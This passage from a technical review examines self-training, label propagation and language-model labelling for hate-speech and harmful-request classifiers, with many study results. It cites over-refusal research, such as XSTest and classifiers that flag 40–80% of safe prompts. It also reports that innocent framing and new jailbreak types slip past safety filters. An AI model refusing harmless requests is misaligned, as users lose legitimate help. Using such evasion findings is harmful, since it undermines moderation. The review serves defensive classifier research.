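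The alterations probably changed the meaning of some tweets. After each kind of alteration, a classifier trained on human labels assigned a different label to about 23–24% of the tweets. In one case, synonym replacement turned a promise of eternal love into an obscenity. Because nobody relabelled the altered tweets, some of the label changes may instead be due to an unstable classifier. But Leite and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Marivate and Sefara in which back-translation lowered accuracy on hate speech by 2.3 points, although altered text helped on general tweets and news.

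Leite and colleagues also report that the Italian competition entry that combined oversampling with self-training, like the recipe in the first section, came 11th of 29 teams on tweets and 5th on news headlines. These rankings don't show how much either method contributed.

### Votes from three classifiers

Alsafari and Sadaoui (2021), in *Ensemble-based Semi-Supervised Learning for Hate Speech Detection*, used three classifiers as teachers instead of one, and trained them on 3,738 Arabic tweets, about 35% of them hateful. One was a support vector machine that used counts of short word and letter sequences, and the other two were neural networks, a CNN and a BiLSTM. All three then labelled a million tweets. The researchers accepted a label either when at least two classifiers agreed with high confidence (majority voting) or when the average of the three scores was high enough (average voting).

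| Classifier | Macro F1, human labels only | Best macro F1 with pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 86.5 | 86.4 |
| CNN | 88.2 | 90.2 |
| BiLSTM | 87.3 | 90.0 |

The neural networks did better with an acceptance threshold of 0.99 than with 0.999. For the CNN, majority voting accepted 62,534 pseudo-labels at 0.99, compared with 15,405 at 0.999. The improved CNN correctly classified 21 more hateful tweets and six more clean ones in a test set of 1,602. ROC-AUC also rose from 0.94 to 0.95 for both networks, so a shift in the decision threshold does not fully explain the gain.

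The gains may be larger when labels are scarcer. Leite and colleagues report that Alsafari and Sadaoui found improvements of up to 7% in a related experiment with few labelled examples.

### Two learners that look at different evidence

Gao, Kuppersmith and Huang (2017), in *Recognizing Explicit and Implicit Hate Speech*, paired two very different learners so that neither would train only on its own output. They started with 20 slurs instead of labelled tweets, much as Yarowsky's program started with clue words. Matching these slurs against 10 million random tweets gave them 8,866 presumed hateful examples. Each round then had three steps:

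1. A slur learner added any word that was more than 100 times as frequent in the presumed hateful tweets as in the random ones, and labelled tweets containing it hateful.
2. A neural network, an LSTM that reads a tweet word by word, trained on the presumed hateful tweets and ten times as many random ones. It then labelled every tweet it scored at 0.9 or higher hateful.
3. The tweets that either learner had found joined the shared set of hateful examples for the next round.

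The slur learner could find hateful tweets that the network missed, and the network could find hateful tweets without slurs. The researchers planned to stop the system once the network's precision on human-labelled tweets fell below 60%. The system ran for four rounds.

One experiment tested classifiers on 62 million tweets from around the 2016 US election. The researchers labelled 5,000 random tweets to estimate how common hate speech was, and found 31 hateful ones, or about 0.6%. They also checked 1,000 of the tweets that each classifier flagged.

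| System | Precision | Estimated recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM trained on 16,000 human labels | 79% | 13% | 0.23 |
| Slur learner alone | 32% | 14% | 0.20 |
| LSTM alone, starting from slurs | 23% | 30% | 0.26 |
| Both learners together | 42% | 58% | 0.49 |

The two learners together had higher precision and recall than either alone, which is good evidence that a second source of information limits the damage from self-training. Errors remained because the system accepted a tweet when either learner flagged it, so one learner's mistakes could still reach the other. Gao and colleagues traced many of the remaining errors to slurs that also have harmless meanings and to words that the targeted groups have reclaimed.

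The advantage over the supervised LSTM is harder to interpret. That LSTM was trained on an older collection in which many of the sexist tweets concerned one television show. It also had the same strict decision threshold of 0.9, and a lower one would have raised its recall but lowered its precision. The recall figures are also rough, because the sample contained only 31 hateful tweets. The true share of hateful tweets could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 0.9%, so the pair's recall could be from about 40% to 80%.

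### When the labels come from a different collection

A classifier trained on one platform or period may have to work on another. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, tested this situation with three English hate-speech collections. They trained BERT on 2,000 to 7,334 human labels from one collection, then adapted it to another without using the second collection's labels. Hateful posts made up 41–53% of the test sets.

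Self-training lowered the classifier's mean ROC-AUC from 0.672 to 0.647 over six combinations of collections. It lowered the score in three combinations and raised it in one. In the other two, no pseudo-labels reached the acceptance threshold of 0.85, so the score stayed the same.

Adding other models helped, and it helped more when the models were less alike. In one experiment, three BERT classifiers were trained on different resamples of the same labels, and each then learned from the posts on which the other two agreed. Together they scored 0.688 before using any pseudo-labels and an average of 0.703 afterwards. When the researchers instead kept the BERT pseudo-labels that agreed most closely with Llama 3, a much larger language model, the average rose to 0.778. Three similar classifiers are likely to make the same mistakes, while Llama 3 had been trained on a great deal of other text.

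Differences between collections may also explain a small negative result with images. *The Hateful Memes Challenge Next Move* (2022) describes an attempt to extend a set of hateful memes with pseudo-labelled memes from another collection. People had to filter the new memes, and adding them didn't improve classification.

### Other recent work

In *Leveraging Semi-Supervised Learning for Multimodal Hate Speech Data Annotation and Detection*, Rammohan, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied FixMatch and two related methods to speech and text. They report that the methods improved detection, with F1 scores of 0.851 on speech, 0.957 on text and 0.959 on both together. Using both raised F1 by only 0.002 over text alone.

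Teams can also use unlabelled posts without pseudo-labelling them. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection* (2026) describes continued pretraining, in which a model learns to fill in missing words in unlabelled web text before it trains on human labels. This raised macro F1 by about 3% on average across four languages. In experiments by Shubeli and colleagues, continued pretraining raised the mean ROC-AUC from 0.672 to 0.711, while self-training lowered it. Continued pretraining can't reinforce a model's mistakes about which posts are hateful, because the model learns to predict words from the text itself.

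### What can these results say about prevalence below 1%?

The table compares the experiments on self-training and label propagation that are described above in enough detail.

| Study | Human labels for training | Positive share in labelled set | Positive share in test set | Change from supervised baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ludwig and colleagues | 200 | 50% | About 36% | Shown only in graphs; rose with pool size |
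| D'Sa and colleagues, larger collection | About 1,000–10,400 | 6% | 6% | Worse with general embeddings; better with task-tuned ones if labels were few |
| D'Sa and colleagues, smaller collection | About 300–3,000 | 6% | 6% | Same pattern |
| Leite and colleagues, OLID | 13,240 | 33% | 28% | +0.6 to +1.5 points of macro F1 |
| Leite and colleagues, ConvAbuse | 2,501 | 13.5% | 15% | +0.2 to +1.1 points of macro F1 |
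| Alsafari and Sadaoui | 3,738 | 35% | 35% | 0 to +2.7 points of macro F1 |
| Gao and colleagues | None; 20 slurs | Not applicable | About 0.6% | +26 points of F1, against a baseline trained on older tweets |
| Shubeli and colleagues | 2,000–7,334, from another collection | About 41–53% | 41–53% | −0.025 in ROC-AUC |

Only Gao and colleagues tested a classifier at a prevalence below 1%. Their paired system wrongly flagged about 0.5% of harmless tweets, but because hateful tweets were so rare, 58% of the tweets it flagged were harmless.

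The F1 scores from the other studies would be much lower on live traffic. Judging by its precision and recall, Alsafari and Sadaoui's best CNN flagged about 90% of the hateful tweets and 8% of the clean ones. With the same error rates in the running example, it would find about 450 of the 500 harmful requests but also raise around 8,000 false alarms, for a precision of roughly 5%. Self-training could still have improved the ranking, but a two-point gain in a test where 35% of the tweets were hateful doesn't show whether the classifier would be usable.

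Ludwig and colleagues varied the share of hate in the pool but not in the test set, so their results show how that share affects pseudo-labelling, but not how the finished classifier performs when hate is rare. Even their least hateful pool contained 100 hateful comments out of 1,000, whereas 1,000 comments from live traffic at a prevalence of 0.5% would contain five.

The ratio rule would do badly on such traffic. If a teacher got 69% of each class right in the pool of 100,000 requests, it would label about 31,200 harmful, and the rule would accept the top 3,120. Only 345 of the requests labelled harmful would be harmful, so at most 11% of the accepted harmful labels could be correct, even with a perfect ranking. The threshold rule could avoid this by accepting very few harmful labels, but the student would then learn little about harm.

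Gao and colleagues showed that bootstrapping can find a rare class when it has a large starting set. They used slurs to collect 8,866 presumed hateful tweets, nearly 900 times the number of harmful requests the company has labelled. Ludwig and colleagues used a number of labels closer to the company's, but they still had 100 hateful examples and tested on comments that were 36% hateful. None of these experiments combined about ten positive labels with a prevalence below 1%, so they can't show whether self-training would improve or worsen the company's classifier.

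## Do requests to language models meet the assumptions?

The hate-speech experiments used public posts, but most harmful requests to a language model ask for help instead of attacking someone, and some users disguise what they want. One study applied FixMatch and two of its successors to requests to language models and reported gains, but about half of its unlabelled requests were harmful. Research on how language models represent requests helps to show whether similar gains are likely on live traffic.

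### Self-training on WildGuardMix

Dinută and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model with 180 million parameters, to label prompts as harmful or harmless, and separately trained it to label responses the same way. Their data came from WildGuardMix, which Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced in *WildGuard*. They kept the labels of 200 or 2,000 items, half of them harmful, and treated the rest of the training set (77,013 prompts or 34,038 responses) as the unlabelled pool. Each result is an average over three random choices of the labelled items.

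FixMatch accepts a pseudo-label if the model is confident in it at that moment. MarginMatch also checks the model's earlier predictions. If z_c is the raw score for class c, it calculates:

margin_c = z_c − highest raw score of any other class

MarginMatch then averages this margin over the passes through the data. A request with a harm probability of 0.97 has a margin of 3.5 for "harmful". If the probability was 0.30 one pass earlier, the margin was −0.8, and the simple average of the two margins is 1.3. It rejects a pseudo-label whose average margin is too low. MultiMatch adds three classifiers on top of one shared network, and each learns mainly from pseudo-labels on which the other two agree. Both methods filter out unstable labels, but neither can catch a mistake that the model makes consistently.

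All three methods need altered copies of each text. The researchers first translated the texts into Russian, German, French or Romanian and back, but the copies were often too similar to the original or meant something completely different. They then had two uncensored language models replace the potentially harmful phrases with others with the same intent, and lightly reword the rest.

The table shows F1 scores for the harmful class on prompts. Aegis 2.0 and OpenAI's moderation set are separate collections that the researchers used only for testing.

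| Method | WildGuardMix, 200 / 2,000 labels | OpenAI set, 200 / 2,000 labels | Aegis 2.0, 200 / 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled set only | 0.748 / 0.828 | 0.531 / 0.659 | 0.642 / 0.769 |
| FixMatch, back-translation | 0.746 / 0.846 | 0.544 / 0.628 | 0.546 / 0.749 |
| MarginMatch, back-translation | 0.767 / 0.836 | 0.518 / 0.627 | 0.570 / 0.725 |
| MultiMatch, back-translation | 0.780 / 0.840 | 0.547 / 0.630 | 0.571 / 0.742 |
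| FixMatch, rewriting | 0.783 / 0.854 | 0.544 / 0.595 | 0.670 / 0.776 |
| MarginMatch, rewriting | 0.783 / 0.855 | 0.583 / 0.579 | 0.670 / 0.762 |
| MultiMatch, rewriting | 0.795 / 0.856 | 0.589 / 0.585 | 0.672 / 0.776 |

A model trained on all the labels scored 0.870 on WildGuardMix. With 200 labels, MultiMatch with rewriting closed almost two-fifths of the gap to that score, and with 2,000 it closed two-thirds. How the researchers altered the texts mattered more than which algorithm they used. With 200 labels, FixMatch gained nothing from back-translation but 3.5 points from rewriting. Increasing the number of labels from 200 to 2,000 helped even more, raising F1 by eight points without any pseudo-labels.

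On the OpenAI set, pseudo-labelling with 2,000 labels made every version worse, lowering F1 from 0.659 to between 0.579 and 0.630. MultiMatch with rewriting did no better there with 2,000 labels than with 200. Dinută and colleagues suggest that their model was too small to generalize well and that the pool, which came from the same dataset as the labels, was not diverse enough. The two datasets may also define harm differently. For instance, WildGuardMix includes copyright violations and misinformation. Pseudo-labels reinforce whatever definition the teacher has learned.

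The gains on responses were smaller. On WildGuardMix, the best method raised F1 from 0.586 to 0.611 with 200 labels and from 0.689 to 0.709 with 2,000, while training on all the labels gave 0.721. Results on other collections varied widely. On responses to the prompts in XSTest, a test suite described below, the score with 200 labels was 0.560 without pseudo-labels and from 0.469 to 0.630 with them. With 2,000 labels, five of the six versions did worse than training on the labelled set alone.

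### How the experiment differs from live traffic

Rao and colleagues' published item counts imply that about 53% of the prompts in the pool were harmful. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) sampled 60,000 items from WildGuardMix and reports the same share in its test set. The share of harmful prompts in the pool was therefore more than 100 times that in the company's traffic, and the pool's class ratio almost matched that of the labelled set. Because the classes were balanced, there was no reason to use SMOTE, and the researchers did not test it.

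Even the smaller labelled set contained 100 harmful prompts, ten times as many as the company has. The researchers also set aside 8,557 labelled prompts for validation, 43 times the size of the smaller labelled set.

Language models wrote about 87% of the items in WildGuardMix's training set, and only 2% came from real conversations with chatbots. Most of the labels came from GPT-4 or an automatic moderation service. Rao and colleagues audited 500 of GPT-4's labels, which matched the annotators' majority vote for 92% of prompts and 82% of responses. Prompts that a model wrote from a fixed list of topics may fall into more distinct groups than real requests do, which would make pseudo-labelling easier.

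The training set also contains 17,821 prompts twice, once with a refusal and once with a compliant answer. Dinută and colleagues' 85,570 training and validation prompts must therefore include more than 16,000 repeats. If they split the data at random, about a third of the validation prompts also appeared in the training data. This would make the validation scores less reliable, but it would not inflate the scores in the table, which come from separate test sets.

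The test set was unlike live traffic too. About 44% of its prompts were harmful, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.62. If the best model's precision and recall were both equal to its F1 of 0.856, its false-positive rate would be 11.5%. In the running example, it would catch 428 of the 500 harmful requests and wrongly flag about 11,400 harmless ones, for a precision of 4%.

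Dinută and colleagues knew of no earlier work on semi-supervised learning for this task, but a study of self-training on attempts to bypass safety rules (discussed below) had appeared eight months earlier. No study from 2026 appears to have repeated their experiment with a rare harmful class or added SMOTE to it.

### Do near neighbours share a label?

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) created *XSTest* to find out whether language models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe ones, which the researchers made by changing the safe prompts as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". These pairs are also a good test of smoothness, the assumption that similar items have the same label.

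Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) used them this way in *Safe-Embed*. (This is not the Kim who wrote the DARP paper.) They wrote 50 more unsafe prompts so that every safe prompt had its own counterpart, then measured the similarity of each pair with 11 embedding models. On their scale, two randomly chosen prompts average 0 and identical ones score 1.

The average similarity was 0.64 for pairs about historical events, such as a safe prompt about why one country invaded another and an unsafe one about why it was right to do so. It was 0.59 for pairs that differed in context, such as stealing a car in a video game or in real life. The models separated pairs involving figures of speech better, at 0.36, but even these were much more similar than random prompts. Two harmful requests on unrelated subjects would probably score close to 0, so a harmful request can be much closer to its harmless counterpart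 than to most other harmful requests. Label propagation would then pass the wrong label between the two prompts in a pair.

Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4 write five harmless variants of each of 939 harmful prompts. Larger embedding models separated the harmful prompts from their variants somewhat better. In one family of models, the similarity between a harmful prompt and its closest harmless variant fell from 0.68 to 0.60 as the model grew from 110 million to 4.9 billion parameters.

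XSTest is deliberately difficult, and most harmless requests in live traffic look nothing like harmful ones. But if even 1% of the harmless requests in the company's pool resembled harmful ones, that 1% would outnumber the harmful requests two to one.

Such pairs also show why synonym replacement is risky for FixMatch. Dinută and colleagues' results on prompts suggest that rewriting with a language model instructed to preserve the intent is a better choice, although it depends on the model recognizing the intent correctly.

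### Is the boundary empty?

Self-training works best if few requests lie near the boundary between the classes. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a safety filter for users in Taiwan, argues that real harmful prompts often develop gradually out of harmless or ambiguous ones. If so, there is no gap between the classes, and the teacher has to divide a continuous range of requests. The paper uses this claim to justify the filter's design and does not present it as a measured result, but it fits the moderate agreement among people who label such prompts. Three annotators labelled each item in WildGuardMix's test set, and their agreement on whether a prompt was harmful was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

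Disguised harmful requests are a more serious problem, because they are written to look harmless. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a classifier built on text embeddings that works well on plainly worded prompts. Giving a harmful request an innocent-looking framing moved its embedding between the harmful and harmless clusters. For one family of disguised requests, the average predicted probability of harm was only 0.05, with very little variation.

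In self-training, disguised requests that confidently score as harmless would do more damage than uncertain ones. If the company accepted every score below 0.05 as a harmless pseudo-label, many of the disguised requests would enter the training data as examples of harmless text. The student would then learn to treat this kind of disguise as a sign of harmlessness. A stricter threshold would keep out more of these requests, but it would not teach the student to recognize them.

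### One harmful region or many?

WildGuardMix divides most of its harmful prompts into 13 kinds, from copyright violations to cyberattacks. Ten harmful examples chosen at random would miss about six kinds on average if all 13 were equally common, and more if some were rarer than others. The gaps matter less if the missing kinds resemble the ones that are present.

There is some evidence that they do. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, looked for a common pattern in hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads a text. The simplest method takes the average hidden state of 100 harmful prompts, subtracts the average of 100 harmless ones, and scales the difference to length 1. This gives a direction w, and the score of a new prompt with hidden state x is:

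score = w · x

Across 12 small models, an improved version of this method had an average ROC-AUC of 0.982. It averaged at least 0.96 on collections it had not trained on. When Llorente-Saguer removed the simple direction from the hidden states of four models and fitted a new one, the average ROC-AUC fell to 0.60, so most of the usable information about harm lay along a single direction.

Malware requests and threats can be far apart from each other even if a single direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Such a direction would help self-training with a linear classifier, which only needs requests to fall on the correct side of a boundary. It would help label propagation less, because that method depends on distances between requests.

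It would also make SMOTE's labels more accurate. If SMOTE interpolates between the hidden states of two harmful requests, the score of the new point is:

score(x_new) = (1 − λ) × score(x_i) + λ × score(x_j)

The synthetic point's score always lies between the scores of the two real requests, so if both of those are above the decision threshold, the synthetic point's score is too. The midpoint between a malware request and a toxin request would then count as harmful, unlike in the earlier three-number example. But no experiment appears to have tested SMOTE on hidden states of this kind.

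Ordinary embeddings are less well organized by class. Qiu and Li classified requests by their distance to the centres of several harmful and several harmless clusters. When they trained the embedding model on labelled examples to place items of the same class close together, accuracy rose by 9.1 to 18.0 percentage points on four benchmarks. This training used 624 to 7,919 labelled items, roughly half of them harmful. A team can therefore make the embeddings fit the smoothness assumption better, but in these experiments that took at least 300 harmful labels.

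An unlabelled pool may not be a good substitute for those labels. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) tested whether distance from an average safe response could identify unsafe ones. Distance alone was a weak signal and was sometimes reversed, with unsafe responses closer to the average than safe ones. Comparing responses with an unlabelled collection helped only to the extent that the collection contained unsafe items. The study concerned responses rather than requests, but a pool of requests with 0.5% harmful items would presumably help little.

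### What happens when requests change?

In Dinută and colleagues' experiment, the labelled set and the pool came from the same collection. On live traffic, the labels are always older than the newest requests. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this delay in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 19,650 harmless requests and about 3,900 jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety rules) from ten months of 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first but 5.5% nine months later.

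The researchers then retrained the detector every week on its own labels for the new requests, without an acceptance threshold. The table shows recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Detector and initial labels | No retraining | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, one month | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Whole network, one week | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
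| Classifier on fixed hidden states, one month | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

With one month of labels, self-training did as well as labelling every request by hand. At a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, it raised recall from 95.8% to 99.7%. At the prevalence in the running example, precision would be 83%, by far the best result for self-training described so far.

The task suited self-training unusually well, though. The researchers generated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by combining different harmful requests with 76 templates that users had shared online. Jailbreaks from the same template are near neighbours with the same label, and a popular template appears many times. The first month also contained around 300 or more jailbreaks, while the company has only ten harmful requests. With only one week of labels, self-training raised recall from 95.5% to 97.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.3%,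 but slightly lowered recall at a rate of 1%.

Self-training also depended on requests changing gradually. Piet and colleagues tested the detector on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that were absent from its training data. Of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. The detector would have labelled the rest harmless, and the next round of self-training could have used those wrong labels.

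Piet and colleagues assume that the correct label for a given request never changes, but it changes when a company's policy bans something it used to allow. The old human labels are then wrong for the affected requests, and a teacher trained on them will pass the old policy on to the student with high confidence. Collecting more unlabelled traffic can't correct this, because people have to relabel the affected examples first.

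### Do hidden states repair the assumptions?

With enough labels, hidden states can separate even very similar requests. In *ShieldHead*, Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on the final hidden states of Gemma2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter chat model, using all of WildGuardMix's training data, about 87,000 items. The classifier had an F1 of 0.95 on XSTest's prompts, 0.76 on the OpenAI set and 0.67 on ToxicChat, a collection of real requests to a chatbot. The high score on XSTest shows that the hidden states contain information about intent as well as subject matter.

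With less varied training data, a classifier may learn something other than harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on the hidden states of seven models. (A different Wang co-wrote the work on imbalanced pseudo-labels.) The classifiers were at least 98% accurate on new examples from the collections they had trained on, but they recognized only 0% to 43% of the harmful prompts in two other collections.

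The researchers then replaced the harmful content of prompts with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers correctly labelled only 8–37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless prompts, accuracy rose to 83–100%. The classifiers had evidently learned the phrasing of harmful prompts in the training data. They also flagged 40–80% of XSTest's safe prompts.

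This seems to contradict Llorente-Saguer's finding that a direction learned from 200 prompts works on other collections. A badly placed decision threshold can't fully explain the difference, because in one case Wang and colleagues' classifier flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in a new collection but none of the harmful prompts in another.

The training data may matter more. For this test, Wang and colleagues trained on harmful questions and harmless instructions, so their classifiers may have partly learned to tell questions from instructions. Llorente-Saguer used instructions for both classes and removed the final punctuation, because a full stop alone separated the two collections almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer also chose the best layer of each model, while Wang and colleagues mainly used the last layer.

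A team with few labels could easily make the same mistake. If most of its ten harmful requests were long, or came from the same user, a classifier could learn to detect that feature instead of harmfulness. Self-training would then add more requests with the same feature to the training data.

Even Llorente-Saguer's results would leave the company with many false alarms. The improved method found 79.7% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%, so if 0.5% of prompts were harmful, its precision would be 29%. It also needed 100 harmful examples, and the prompts were all in English, plainly worded and undisguised. Llorente-Saguer compared XSTest's safe prompts with harmful prompts from other collections, so the comparison did not test whether the method could separate XSTest's closely matched pairs.

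The most direct evidence on self-training with hidden states is the last row of the jailbreak table. With true labels, the classifier on fixed hidden states reached a recall of 99.9%, so the hidden states contained the necessary information. When it was trained on its own labels, recall fell from 96.4% to 95.6%. The drop is small and comes from a single run, but it suggests that good representations alone don't prevent self-training from reinforcing a teacher's mistakes.

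### The assumptions compared with the evidence

| Assumption | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Near neighbours have the same label | Embeddings place XSTest's safe and unsafe pairs close together; training on labelled examples improves the grouping | Often fails for lookalikes |
| Few requests lie near the boundary | Harmful requests can develop gradually from harmless ones, and disguise makes them look harmless | Doubtful |
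| Altered copies keep their label | Rewriting worked better than back-translation on prompts, but a one-word change can reverse the label | Depends on how the team alters the text |
| The labelled set covers every kind of harm | Ten examples can't cover WildGuardMix's 13 kinds | Fails in the running example |
| Points between harmful requests are harmful | One direction in hidden states separates most plainly worded harmful prompts | Plausible for hidden states, but untested with SMOTE |
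| Labelled and unlabelled requests come from the same distribution | Weekly self-training kept up with gradual change but missed new kinds of jailbreak | Holds only while requests change slowly and the policy stays the same |

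## Do language-model labels or better-chosen human labels work better?

For a team with ten harmful examples, language-model labels and better-chosen human labels probably both work better than self-training, because they add information that the team's first classifier lacks. The evidence is mostly indirect, since few researchers have compared these methods at the same number of human labels. Such comparisons also favour methods that use a large language model, because they leave out the many human judgements that the model's developer paid for during training.

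A team can use a language model to label the pool according to a written policy, or to write new harmful examples. The team can also keep human labellers and choose more carefully which examples they label, which is called active learning.

### Labels from a written policy

A self-trained teacher learns what counts as harmful from the labelled set. If the ten harmful requests include no threats, the teacher is unlikely to give threats a high score. A large language model relies on the policy text and its pretraining, so it can label a threat harmful even if nobody has labelled one before. Its mistakes don't depend on which ten harmful requests the company drew.

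Language models' labelling errors can still be systematic. A model that misapplies one clause of the policy will misapply it throughout the pool, so labelling a larger pool only repeats the mistake. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Suicide Detection on Social Media*, Nguyen and Pham (2024) used Qwen2-72B-Instruct to sort 1,500 Reddit posts into four levels of suicide risk. The model put some posts in the most severe category because they described a past attempt, even though the writers said they now wanted to live. A second prompt, which asked whether the writer had moved on, corrected this. A self-trained teacher would have needed new labelled examples to learn the same distinction. Changing the prompt doesn't require them, but someone has to notice the mistake first.

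To remove other mistakes, Nguyen and Pham kept a label only if two smaller models, both fine-tuned on 500 human-labelled posts, agreed with it. About 900 of the 1,500 posts passed. The filter removes a wrong label unless both smaller models make the same mistake. The 600 discarded posts were probably the hardest, so this filter has the same weakness as a high acceptance threshold.

Low prevalence is as much a problem for a language model as for any other classifier. GPT-4 labelled 92% of WildGuardMix's prompts correctly overall. A model that labelled 92% of each class correctly in the running example would find 460 of the 500 harmful requests but wrongly flag 7,960 harmless ones, so its precision would be about 5%. Everyday requests are probably easier to label than WildGuardMix's prompts, and current models are much stronger than GPT-4, but high precision would still require an extremely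 low false-positive rate.

### Learning from two impure pools

A classifier trained directly on a language model's labels treats them all as correct. *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (Asano, Kozuno and Baba, 2025) uses the labels only to divide the pool into two groups, the items the language model labelled positive and the rest. Both groups contain mislabelled items, but the method works as long as the first has a higher share of truly positive items and the team can estimate both shares.

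Call the share of truly harmful requests θ in the flagged part and θ′ in the unflagged part. Each part is a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, so a team can work out the average of any quantity over the harmful requests by subtraction:

harmful average = [(1 − θ′) × flagged average − (1 − θ) × unflagged average] / (θ − θ′)

Suppose a language model with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate labels the company's pool. It flags 1,445 requests, 450 of them harmful, so θ is 31%. The other 98,555 include 50 harmful ones, so θ′ is 0.05%. If a certain word appears in 25% of the flagged requests and 5% of the unflagged ones, the formula implies that it appears in about 69% of harmful requests, although nobody knows which of the flagged requests are harmful. A similar formula gives the average over harmless requests:

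harmless average = [θ × unflagged average − θ′ × flagged average] / (θ − θ′)

The method applies both formulas to the classifier's loss to estimate what it would be on correctly labelled data. Because the formulas involve subtraction, this estimate can fall below zero, and the classifier can then overfit by pushing it even lower. The "robust" version penalizes negative values to prevent this. The trained classifier then relabels the whole pool, splitting it into two new parts, and the process repeats.

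An earlier Japanese paper by the same researchers (2025) compared this two-part method with ordinary training on the model's labels. Five small open models supplied the first labels for three tasks: detecting fake news, detecting satire in Romanian, and judging whether a chatbot's answer was safe. Accuracy fell over successive rounds with ordinary training but rose in most cases with the two-part method. In a test with one of the models, estimating θ and θ′ from 50 human labels gave accuracy close to that achieved by estimating them from all the true labels.

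The later paper also tested a method that accepts only high-confidence predictions in each round, much as self-training does. It eventually matched the two-part method on fake news when Llama 3 supplied the first labels, but did poorly on the satire and safety tasks. Asano and colleagues conclude that a confidence filter can't remove enough of the wrong labels if the first labels are too inaccurate. Inaccurate first labels also limit their own method, which improved little on fake news when those labels were only about 60% accurate, although it improved a protein-classification task that started at about 55%.

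These results are promising, but two features of the method make it harder to use on rare harmful requests. One is that it requires an estimate of θ′. In the example, only one unflagged request in 2,000 is harmful, so the company would find about one harmful request if it spent its entire labelling budget on unflagged requests, and almost certainly none if it labelled only fifty.

The other is the formulas' assumption that flagged harmful requests resemble unflagged harmful ones, and that flagged harmless requests resemble unflagged harmless ones. This holds if the language model makes its mistakes at random. If the model never flags threats, the subtraction can't recover what they look like. If most false alarms are questions about computer security, the formula will treat the vocabulary of those questions as evidence of harm. The method can therefore correct for the language model's error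 rate, but not fully for mistakes concentrated in particular kinds of request.

### Google Ads: review a few images, then spread the labels

Running a large language model on every item is expensive. Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, describe how Google avoided this when it looked for advertising images with nudity or other sexual content. The system has four steps:

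1. Select likely violations, such as images similar to known violations or from accounts that have broken the rules before. Remove duplicates and take a varied sample of the rest.
2. Have a large language model that can process images label the sample. Policy experts wrote its prompt and checked it on a small labelled set, and further tuning adjusted it.
3. Copy each label to near-duplicates of the image.
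4. Use all the labelled images to find candidates for the next round.

The first step selected about 400,000 (0.1%) of the 400 million images collected over 30 days. Copying the labels doubled the number of ads labelled as violations. The system labelled about twice as many images as an earlier model that didn't use a large language model, and with higher precision. It helped remove more than 15% of the views of image ads that broke this policy.

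The system limits the damage from errors by using label propagation differently in two steps. In the first step, propagation only selects images for review, so a wrong match leads to one unnecessary review. In the third step, it assigns labels, but only to near-duplicates, where the smoothness assumption is safest. Self-training turns guesses into training labels without this review. The language model's mistakes can still spread, because every near-duplicate of a mislabelled image gets the same wrong label. The search also starts from known violations, so a new kind of violation from a new account may never reach the language model.

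This approach suits advertising because many ad images are nearly identical. Requests to a language model probably include fewer near-duplicates, apart from jailbreak templates that users share. Qiao and colleagues also found that the results depended strongly on the embeddings, as D'Sa and colleagues did for hate speech.

*Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (2024) describes a later system that includes human review. It compares each image with written descriptions of what a policy covers and what it doesn't. The system decides clear matches automatically and sends unclear ones to a fine-tuned language model, and people review the images on which that model has low confidence. This reserves human labels for difficult cases, but people don't see the mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

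### Writing new harmful examples

A language model can also write harmful requests instead of labelling real ones. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *HarmAug* on a small classifier with 435 million parameters. (This is not the Lee who wrote *Pseudo-Label*.) They started with the WildGuardMix training set and had a two-billion-parameter model write 100,000 harmful instructions. Other models wrote a refusal and a harmful answer to each instruction. Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter safety classifier, then labelled each instruction alone and with each response. They trained the small classifier on the original and synthetic items together.

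The table compares the results with those from EDA, a simpler method that swaps, inserts and deletes words in existing examples. All columns except the last show PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Training data | OpenAI set | ToxicChat | HarmBench | WildGuardMix | Average | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix only | 0.787 | 0.684 | 0.881 | 0.834 | 0.796 | 0.727 |
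| With altered copies (EDA) | 0.839 | 0.714 | 0.879 | 0.832 | 0.816 | 0.713 |
| With synthetic instructions | 0.879 | 0.755 | 0.884 | 0.827 | 0.836 | 0.736 |

The synthetic instructions raised PR-AUC by nine points on the OpenAI set and seven on ToxicChat, but did not help on WildGuardMix, where the original training data already matched the test set. This suggests that they helped mainly by covering kinds of request that the original data lacked. A clustering program found 65 groups of prompts in the original data and 332 in the combined data. A shift in the decision threshold can explain many of SMOTE's gains on other measures, but it can't explain these gains in PR-AUC.

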